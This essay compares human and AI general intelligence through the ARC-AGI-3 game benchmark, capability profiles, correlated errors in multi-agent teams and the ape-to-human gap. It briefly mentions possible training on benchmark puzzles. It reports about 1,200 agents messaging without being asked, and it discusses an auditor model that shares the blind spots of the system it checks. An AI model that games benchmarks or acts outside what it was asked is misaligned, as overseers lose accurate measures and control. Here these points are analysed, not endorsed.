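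School is the one kind of training that does seem to have wide effects. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data from more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by 1 to 5 points. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary suggests that school improves particular skills rather than the general factor. School covers many subjects, so it may improve many abilities one at a time.

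Transfer can also fail because people don't notice that something they know is relevant. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Only about 10% thought of this. Some students had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, and about 30% of these solved the problem. When the experimenters told them the story might help, about 75% did.

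Most students could apply the idea, but fewer than half of those students thought of it unprompted. Human knowledge can be relevant to anything, as Fodor said, but people often fail to make the connection.

### Games without instructions

A more direct test of a general capacity is to give people and machines tasks that neither has practised and measure how fast they learn them. Chollet designed such puzzles because he defines intelligence as efficient learning, but AI models have quickly improved at them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3.0% on a harder second set. Within a year, the best models could solve nearly all of the original set.

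Some of that progress probably came from practice. The puzzles are coloured grids, which models receive as grids of digits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 named the right colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the instructions didn't mention colours or the name of the test. The paper comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. Gemini's training data evidently included many of these puzzles. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, until the hidden test puzzles are no longer unfamiliar.

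ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what she controls, what each action does, what to avoid and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. In later levels, she has to combine what she learned in earlier ones.

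The designers tried to rule out other ways of succeeding. Games may rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with goals, but not on letters, numbers, pictures of keys or the convention that green means "go". Random play must win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers consider two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

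Models play each hidden game for the first time and score points for using few actions. On each level they complete, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. A model that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

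The human baseline is more demanding than a typical person's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median performance among players who completed it, so players who got stuck don't count.

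### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The best models failed almost completely at first. Scores then rose faster than on either earlier version.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | What carried over between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | The model's previous reply |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official test conditions |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Notes the model chose to keep |
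| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when long |

A model would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every game and took three or four times as many actions as the human baseline. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 then quadrupled the record in July, The Decoder reported.

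According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It typically wrote the rules of a new game as short logical statements, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. People may master new subjects in a similar way, as suggested earlier, by translating them into a form their minds already handle well.

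These results make part of the argument in *ARC-AGI-3* out of date. The paper claimed in March that an AI model can reason well only about subjects it knows, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The games were meant to expose this difference, but Astra learned them. The claim about people was also too strong, as S.F.'s performance with letters and the chess masters' performance with random positions show.

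Training may explain part of the rise, because developers can train their systems on similar games once a benchmark is public. The hidden games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which limits how much such training helps, but outsiders can't check what a company trained on. A person who had played thousands of puzzle games would also have an advantage at a new one, but she would still have learned it.

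### What the harness contributes

Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model with different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. The gap between them shows how much performance depends on memory, but the scores are not directly comparable because ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort and each score comes from a different level.

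| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, the model scored considerably higher when it used more effort. With its earlier reasoning, it scored almost full marks at all these effort levels, and the tests cost less. Much of the extra effort therefore seems to have gone into repeating reasoning the model had not written down.

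The same thing had happened with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under official conditions and did far better when it could keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. With those settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for this set-up is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, because OpenAI used the public games, which are easier.

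A harness can supply flexibility or only memory, depending on what it contains. Researchers at Duke University wrote one with strategies for particular games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The researchers had worked out how to play, so the flexibility was theirs. According to ARC Prize's description, the harness that took Astra to 99.9% contains no such advice. It lets the model remember, but the model still has to discover the rules.

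Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that the higher score depends on heavy tuning of prompts and on software that rival companies can't use. The software objection is a good reason to use the lower score when comparing companies. It matters less when comparing AI with people, because every human player could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. People would also do badly if they forgot everything but a few notes after each move. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings were acceptable if developers clearly reported them and their cost.

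A more serious objection in the same article is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same position always has the same result, so a player can establish a rule in one or two trials. A doctor who changes a treatment may wait months for a result, and a patient who recovers might have done so anyway. ARC Prize itself does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

### Experience before and during a task

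In one sense Astra learns faster than people, because it needed about half as many actions per level. But the benchmark counts only actions in the game, not the time or money spent on thinking. The test in which Astra scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while most people finish a game in minutes.

The count also leaves out experience from before the game. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as much. Children also have years of seeing and touching things, and whatever evolution has built into their brains, so the true ratio is smaller. Still, it is hard to argue that a model learns language from as little experience as a child does.

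Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience combined, but the benchmark measures only a small part of the experience. Anyone who defines intelligence as the speed of learning from birth can therefore still say that people are ahead. For judging how quickly a system will adapt to a new job, its performance when it starts is more relevant, and Astra is ahead on these games.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, before its release, was a small network that learned from rewards as it played. The network stored what it learned by adjusting its own connections during play. It scored 12.58%, far more than the large models managed on the full set in March, though the games were different. The same survey notes that more than 1,200 people played the preview and mostly succeeded.

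Large language models usually don't retain what they learn from one task to the next. Their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed while people use them. A model can learn a game while playing it because the earlier moves remain in its *context*, the text it takes in before each reply. A new task normally starts with an empty context, so the model must learn the same game again the next day. A person remembers the game and probably plays the next one better too.

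In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. A model that lacks this ability can partly make up for it by saving notes to a file and reading them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills. S.F. could have written down his system of running times, but a friend who read it would still have needed months of practice to remember 79 digits.

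### Capability profiles

A single score can be misleading because a system can be excellent at a new game but unable to remember it the next day. A *capability profile* compares a system's score on each ability with human scores. Researchers call a very uneven profile *jagged*.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence that descends partly from Carroll's hierarchy, and give each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100% would be AGI. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025:

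| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled, but the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Adding the points means that this zero takes away a tenth of the possible total. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 zero overall. Which method is more accurate depends on the job. Someone who forgot every client overnight could still work as a translator but could hardly work as a manager. Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores uses a similar kind of multiplication.

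Burnell and colleagues, who did their work at Google DeepMind, object that such efforts leave out parts of human thought and lack good comparisons with people. They propose ten faculties:

- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning;
- generation, which means producing speech, text and actions;
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, which include planning and cognitive flexibility;
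- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others.

Burnell and colleagues would test a system on many hidden tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The people and the system would need access to the same tools, since otherwise a test of historical knowledge might only measure access to a search engine. The researchers have not yet scored a real system, and the three profiles in their paper are of imaginary ones. They say that good tests are still lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

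Both lists come from the study of people, so they may not suit machines. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human categories may be irrelevant to AI and that AI may have abilities with no human counterpart. Language models, for example, take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. The lists do not always suit people either. Someone blind from birth would lose all 10 points for vision on Hendrycks's scale, but few people would conclude that she has only 90% of general intelligence.

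Jaggedness also depends on the choice of standard. If we measure every ability against the average adult, the average adult's profile is flat by definition. On a scale based on what computers do well, people would look very uneven, because they can easily walk through a crowd but struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers. A jagged profile can still help an employer judge which human jobs a system can do, but it does not show that the system lacks a general way of learning.

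The same test can measure different things in people and models. In another of their tests, Haznitrama and colleagues hid tokens in boxes, which players opened one at a time while trying to avoid boxes that could not hold a token. Psychologists use this as a test of working memory. People scored 0.90 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. GPT-5 always had the record but scored 0.63 on the hard version with pictures. It scored 0.99 when a description in words accompanied the pictures, so its main difficulty was apparently with reading the pictures rather than with memory.

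## How groups of AI agents differ from groups of people

An *AI agent* is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web or running programs, until it finishes a task. Developers often run several agents that divide up work and pass on results, as people in a team do. A developer who needs another agent can copy an existing one, including everything it remembers, while an employer who needs another worker has to find and train one. Copying makes groups of agents quick to assemble but also makes their members likely to share the same mistakes.

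### What computers add

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of AI over biological minds that increase as computers improve. Its authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

| Advantage | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | A model can take in several books within seconds. | One book takes hours. |
| Processing speed | Faster chips, or more of them, speed up reasoning. | Nobody can speed up a brain in this way. |
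| Memory | A model can memorise large parts of the internet. | Most people can hold only a few digits in mind at once. |
| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer. | Nobody can move to a better brain. |
| Copying | Developers can copy a program and its memories exactly. | A new expert needs years of training. |
| Sharing experience | Copies can exchange complete records of what they did, and even adjustments to their parameters. | People have to explain or demonstrate. |

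In Henrich's model of net-makers, an exact copy doesn't fall short of the expert at all, so $\alpha$ is zero and the skill never declines. Exact copies also make no lucky mistakes, so $\beta$ is zero and the skill never improves, however many copies there are. Improvement has to come from what the copies do afterwards. If they try different things, a developer can copy the one that does best.

Copying also changes turnover. A hospital loses much of what a nurse knows when she retires, while a developer can pause an agent, store it and restart it years later. But if a company withdraws a model, every copy becomes unavailable at once. When Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* to two more sets of tasks, they could not include Claude Sonnet 3.7 because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

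Faster communication could make large organisations simpler. A manager who spoke to each of 10,000 employees for ten minutes would need about 42 working weeks, so companies have layers of managers instead. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to everyone. Its copies could hold all the conversations at once, but something would still have to turn 10,000 conversations into one plan. Agents today mostly exchange written messages, and an agent that summarises a long task for another leaves things out, as a person does.

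People have no equivalent of sharing parameter adjustments. During training, copies of an AI model could work on different tasks, average the changes to their parameters and all apply the result, so that each copy learned from the work of every other. This requires the copies to have the same parameters. Deployed agents usually have fixed parameters, so they have to share notes and files instead.

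Genewein and colleagues point out that records of somebody else's work can also mislead a learner. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong enough to tolerate it, and her records don't mention how they looked. A model that learns from these records may conclude that the drug is safe for everyone.

### Superintelligence as better than a large group

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), as they define it, must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time, so it would do more than 100,000 person-years of expert work in about a year.

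The experts are limited to technology from 2010 because better technology makes people more capable. Without a cut-off date, they could build an artificial superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

It makes sense to compare AI with groups because companies routinely design airliners, which no individual could do alone. An AI system that could design one would exceed the abilities of any single person, but not those of people working together. The comparison is hard to carry out, though, because researchers could give an AI system a problem that a scientific field worked on between 2010 and 2020, but its training data probably includes the field's results.

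The definition of ASI counts millions of copies as one system, so a group of human-level agents could qualify even if no single agent did. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such agents, each running far faster than a person, would amount to ASI, but they leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together. They think human groups benefit from dividing work and from specialists' different knowledge, while today's agents often "specialise" only in having different instructions.

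### Why a hundred copies may count as two

Suppose that 100 agents each estimate how long a bridge repair will take, and an engineer averages their answers. If some guess too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. An error that all the agents share remains in the average. If one agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has a variance of

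$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

For independent agents this would be $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent agents:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A group of 100 agents is equivalent to about 9 independent agents when the correlation between them, $\rho$, is 0.1, and to fewer than 2 when it is 0.6. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 when $\rho = 0.1$.

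Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Averaging or voting removes the mistakes that come from this randomness, but not those that come from training. If the model learned that concrete reaches full strength in a day, 100 copies asked how long it takes will all give too short a time.

People share errors too, especially if they trained at the same college or have already heard one another's opinions. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as population figures. When students could see others' estimates, their answers became more alike but the group did not become more accurate.

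Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one collection of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, found in the same year that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

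The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while $\rho$ describes errors in numerical estimates, so it doesn't mean that $\rho$ is 0.6. Some of the agreement may also come from the tests. A wrong option can tempt anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The results are still good evidence that models from different companies are far from independent.

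The formula applies only when every member answers the same question. If 100 agents each read a different contract, they can finish nearly 100 times as fast as one agent, whatever the correlation between their errors. Divided work has a different limit, which is the share of it that has to happen in sequence. If this share is $s$, and the rest divides perfectly, $n$ agents speed up the work by a factor of

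$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which is the same formula with $s$ in place of $\rho$. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 agents are about 9 times as fast as one.

Shared errors also matter when work is divided, because they can be harder to notice. One hundred paralegals who misread a contract clause would probably misread it in different ways, and somebody might notice that their summaries disagreed. One hundred copies of an AI agent may all misread it in the same way, which makes the mistake look like a consensus.

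### Teams compared with single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a team worked in one of four ways: they had no contact and a program joined their results, they discussed the task with one another, they reported to a coordinator, or they had both a coordinator and some discussion. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The table shows average success rates.

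| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Arrangement of the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Discussion |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | Discussion |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | No contact |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | Coordinator and discussion |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Coordinator and discussion |

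Choosing the best of four team arrangements after seeing the results overstates how well the teams did, and even so they were clearly better than a single agent only at financial analysis. There, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could see the inventory and looking up the recipe was instantaneous. Teams whose agents had no contact with each other succeeded only 17.0% of the time.

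Across all tasks and arrangements, teams scored on average 0.3% lower than single agents. This average is weak evidence about teams in general because it depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Without financial analysis, teams would have scored about 15% lower, and without Minecraft, about 10% higher. The small differences are also uncertain, since the tests of software repair and command-line work used only 20 tasks each.

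Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. At office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, teams that discussed the task did slightly better. At command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, a coordinator made the results worse. Whether the work divides naturally seems to matter more. Their statistical model does little to settle this. With 20 parameters, including several measures of coordination, it explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, while a version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

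They also estimate that agents with no contact amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often teams failed. Overall, teams without contact failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% compared with 53%).

Because the total number of steps was limited, this is a fair test of how a team is organised but not of the benefit of adding members. An employer who hires three more analysts gets their work in addition to everyone else's, whereas each agent in these teams had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Teams with more computing power might have done better at tasks that are easy to divide. The models also date from 2025, and developers may since have trained newer ones to work in teams.

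### Agents with no reason to reply

In these teams, the software made agents pass on their work. In human groups, wages, friendship and reputation give people reasons to help one another. MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million accounts, leaves agents free to decide whether to read or answer a post. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether its agents would show collective intelligence without anyone organising them. They posted three kinds of task from accounts set up to look like ordinary agents.

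The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Over 98% of the posts got no comments. About four of the questions (0.19%) got at least one comment with the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

These figures mostly reflect questions that got no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, MoltBook's agents produced a right answer to four, GPT-5.2 to five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to seven, differences too small to mean much. The discussions did not reliably help other models either. Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models, of which three then did better, five did worse and one did the same. The largest change was four questions, and GPT-5.2's score without any help differed by two questions between two runs.

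For the second task, Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems and had other accounts supply the necessary facts in separate comments, such as a basketball player's points per game in one and the number of games in another. MoltBook's own agents didn't reply to 93 of the problems. They left 17 comments on the other ten. Twelve of these comments attempted an answer and 11 were right, so the agents could evidently combine facts from several sources when they tried.

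The third task was to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no replies. The other 15 got 17 replies in total, of which six continued the count correctly and ten were off-topic or spam.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, which is convincing for MoltBook. But the study did not compare the agents with people, and a stranger who posted 2,158 exam questions on a human social network would probably be ignored too. The data also don't show how many agents saw each post. AI agents are not always silent, since METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without being asked.

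### Institutions for agents

Human groups also rely on institutions, which let strangers work together by giving them defined roles. A court can function whoever the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge does. Evans and colleagues argue that large groups of agents will need institutions too. They would extend this idea to oversight. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination.

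Copies of an AI agent may need some institutions less than people do. Companies spend a great deal on contracts and supervision because employees have interests of their own, while developers could give all the copies the same goal. But institutions also protect groups from honest mistakes, and copies are worse at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose hiring software makes a discriminatory decision in 10% of cases. If an auditor's errors are independent of the software's and it misses one in ten of these decisions, 1% of all decisions are both discriminatory and undetected. If the auditor is a copy of the same model and shares its blind spots, it might miss six in ten and leave 6%. Separating roles therefore gives much less protection when the same model fills them all.

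### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues write that the debate in reasoning models' intermediate steps "causally accounts for" the models' greater accuracy. They cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with their essay. Kim, Lai and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they write only that the social structure of reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be more than a side effect.

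Kim, Lai and colleagues collected the reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems. They used another language model to count four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling them. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than that of a similar model without the same training in reasoning.

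However, the definitions make it easy to classify reasoning as a debate. For example, "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, although one person checking her own sums might say it. In tests on transcripts of human debates, the method estimated the number of speakers well. This shows that it can count speakers when there are several, but not that a model's reasoning contains any speakers.

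Their experiments are better evidence because they changed the behaviour and measured the result. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked. The task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's success rate on 1,024 such puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the four conversational behaviours became more common.

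So the change caused the improvement, but debate may not have been the reason. The model also checked its results almost six more times per puzzle, and checking directly helps solve this kind of puzzle. If conversation were the cause, other conversational patterns should have worked nearly as well, but strengthening randomly chosen ones raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening unrelated patterns did. Most of the gain of nearly 28 points therefore seems to come from something more specific to surprise, perhaps a tendency to stop and reconsider.

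Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained small models on worked solutions before rewarding them for correct answers. Some models saw solutions written as dialogues, and others saw the same problems solved in monologues. Early in the reward training, one model scored about 38% when it had been trained on dialogues and 28% when it had been trained on monologues. Later in the reward training, another model scored 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. The form of the solutions clearly mattered in this experiment, although the dialogues may also have contained more checking.

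Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of several leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A written debate may therefore contribute less to the answer than it appears to.

Encouraging small models to question themselves can improve their performance on some puzzles, but nobody has shown that simulated debate explains the accuracy of large models. Even if it does, every side of the debate comes from the same parameters. The debate can expose an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

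### Cultural technologies or agents

James Evans, who co-wrote the essay, had taken a rather different position a year earlier. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), which he wrote with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi, argues that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. It compares them to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information. A price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, someone who asks a model about a leaking roof is really consulting the roofers whose advice it learned from.

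This view explains why copies of a model add so little to an averaged judgement. A hundred copies of an encyclopaedia contain no more information than one, and they all have the same misprints. The view also helps explain why models from different companies make similar mistakes, since they learn from much the same text.

The comparison with a library fits less well with what agents did in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. A library holds the knowledge needed for this, but somebody has to read the books and do the work. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of games that came without instructions. Farrell and colleagues were writing about models rather than agents, and they accepted that future systems might be different. A model that acts through tools for days and changes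 its plan when something fails is an agent in the ordinary sense.

An AI agent can still be a product of culture. The trainee electrician learned nearly everything she knows about wiring from other people, but she still decides where to put the cable. AI agents can also add to the culture they learned from by leaving behind software, proofs or notes, which later agents can read and developers can use to train the next model. Genewein and colleagues compare this process to cultural evolution, and they cite a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks use in their calculations.

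A faster method adds to human knowledge, but it answers a question that mathematicians had already asked, in terms they had already invented. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one possible obstacle to ASI is that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data, as people had to do before there was anyone to learn from.

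## What separates humans from other apes, and whether AI could make a similar jump

The common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, who lived six million years ago, had no written knowledge to learn from. Humans have since sent probes to Mars, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Yet a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Some AI researchers infer from this that a fairly small improvement could also make an AI system vastly more capable, perhaps with little warning.

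### The argument from apes to AI

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats human evolution as evidence of how much ability a mind gains when its design improves. The argument from apes has five steps:

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall design.
2. People have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, in fields that have little in common.
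3. So a modest change in a mind can bring a very large gain in what it can do.
4. Developers can change an AI system at least as much as evolution changed apes, and much faster.
5. So an AI system might also become vastly more capable in a short time.

The increase in brain size may understate how much evolution changed the brain. In *New report*, an online summary of the paper, Yudkowsky writes that most of the difference between modern people and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, was probably "improved software". If so, tripling the size of an AI model would not reproduce the jump. Nobody knows how much the software changed, and it may have changed a lot.

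The second step compares chimpanzees with people who have inherited thousands of generations of discoveries. Before most of those discoveries, people with similar brains were much closer to chimpanzees in what they could build. Yudkowsky recognises this problem and asks in his summary how much of the gap comes from people being individually smarter, and how much from a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge.

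### Three explanations of the gap

If people have one general capacity, evolution may have improved abilities that apes already had, such as memory, learning and planning. Someone who plans further ahead will be better at hunting, building boats and feuding with neighbours. This would explain why people are ahead of other apes in so many fields at once, including some too new for evolution to have prepared them for.

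If the mind is a collection of specialised abilities, evolution may have given humans a few that chimpanzees lack, such as grammar and a better understanding of other minds. Even if these abilities are narrow, they could affect everything people do. People can use grammar, for example, to discuss any subject.

On the cultural view, the important change was that people learned more from one another. Suppose a group adds 1% to its knowledge each generation but forgets 2%, so its knowledge never builds up. If slightly better copying cuts the loss to 0.5%, the group's knowledge grows by 0.5% per generation. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, it knows more than 20,000 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in a mind can bring a vast but slow gain. Henrich's model of net-makers has a similar threshold between losing knowledge and accumulating it.

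### One set of tests for children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people simply have more general intelligence than other apes, children who have not yet started school should be ahead by about the same amount on every kind of task. If people mainly have special skills for learning from others, these children should be ahead on social tasks but not on physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia.

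Each of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to find hidden rewards, judge which of two quantities was larger, or work out from a rattle which cup was full. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, use hints such as pointing, follow someone's gaze, or understand what a person was trying to do. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses.

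| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Cause and effect | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved specialised social skills, which children use to learn everything else from their culture. This combines the second and third explanations.

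Two tasks have a large effect on the averages. Learning by watching was a single task with three trials, but it counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The only physical task that required using a tool gave each child or ape a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. Without this task, the children would score about 73% on physical tasks and the chimpanzees about 67%. So with both tasks removed, the children are still further ahead on social tasks, but they also lead on physical ones instead of tying.

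The children did better than the chimpanzees on all three other tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that people may instead be better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the intentions behind others' actions. That would be a fairly general ability, even if it first evolved for dealing with other people.

Guessing may also hide differences. It was possible to guess the right answer in 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. Suppose one animal knows the answer 20% of the time, another knows it 60% of the time, and both otherwise guess between two cups. They will score 60% and 80% on average, so a real difference of 40 points looks like 20.

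Age is a more serious difficulty. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because school had not yet influenced them, but toddlers' brains are also immature, and a general capacity that takes years to develop might not show yet. The tie on physical tasks is therefore weak evidence that adult humans owe their advantage on such tasks to culture.

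Critics also question whether the conditions were equal. The blog *Thinking as a Hobby* (2008) objects that the experimenters spoke to the children, and suggests that they might have done much worse in silence, though nobody had tested this. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue more generally that such studies mistake effects of upbringing for differences between species, because children grow up in families that constantly point at things and apes in sanctuaries do not.

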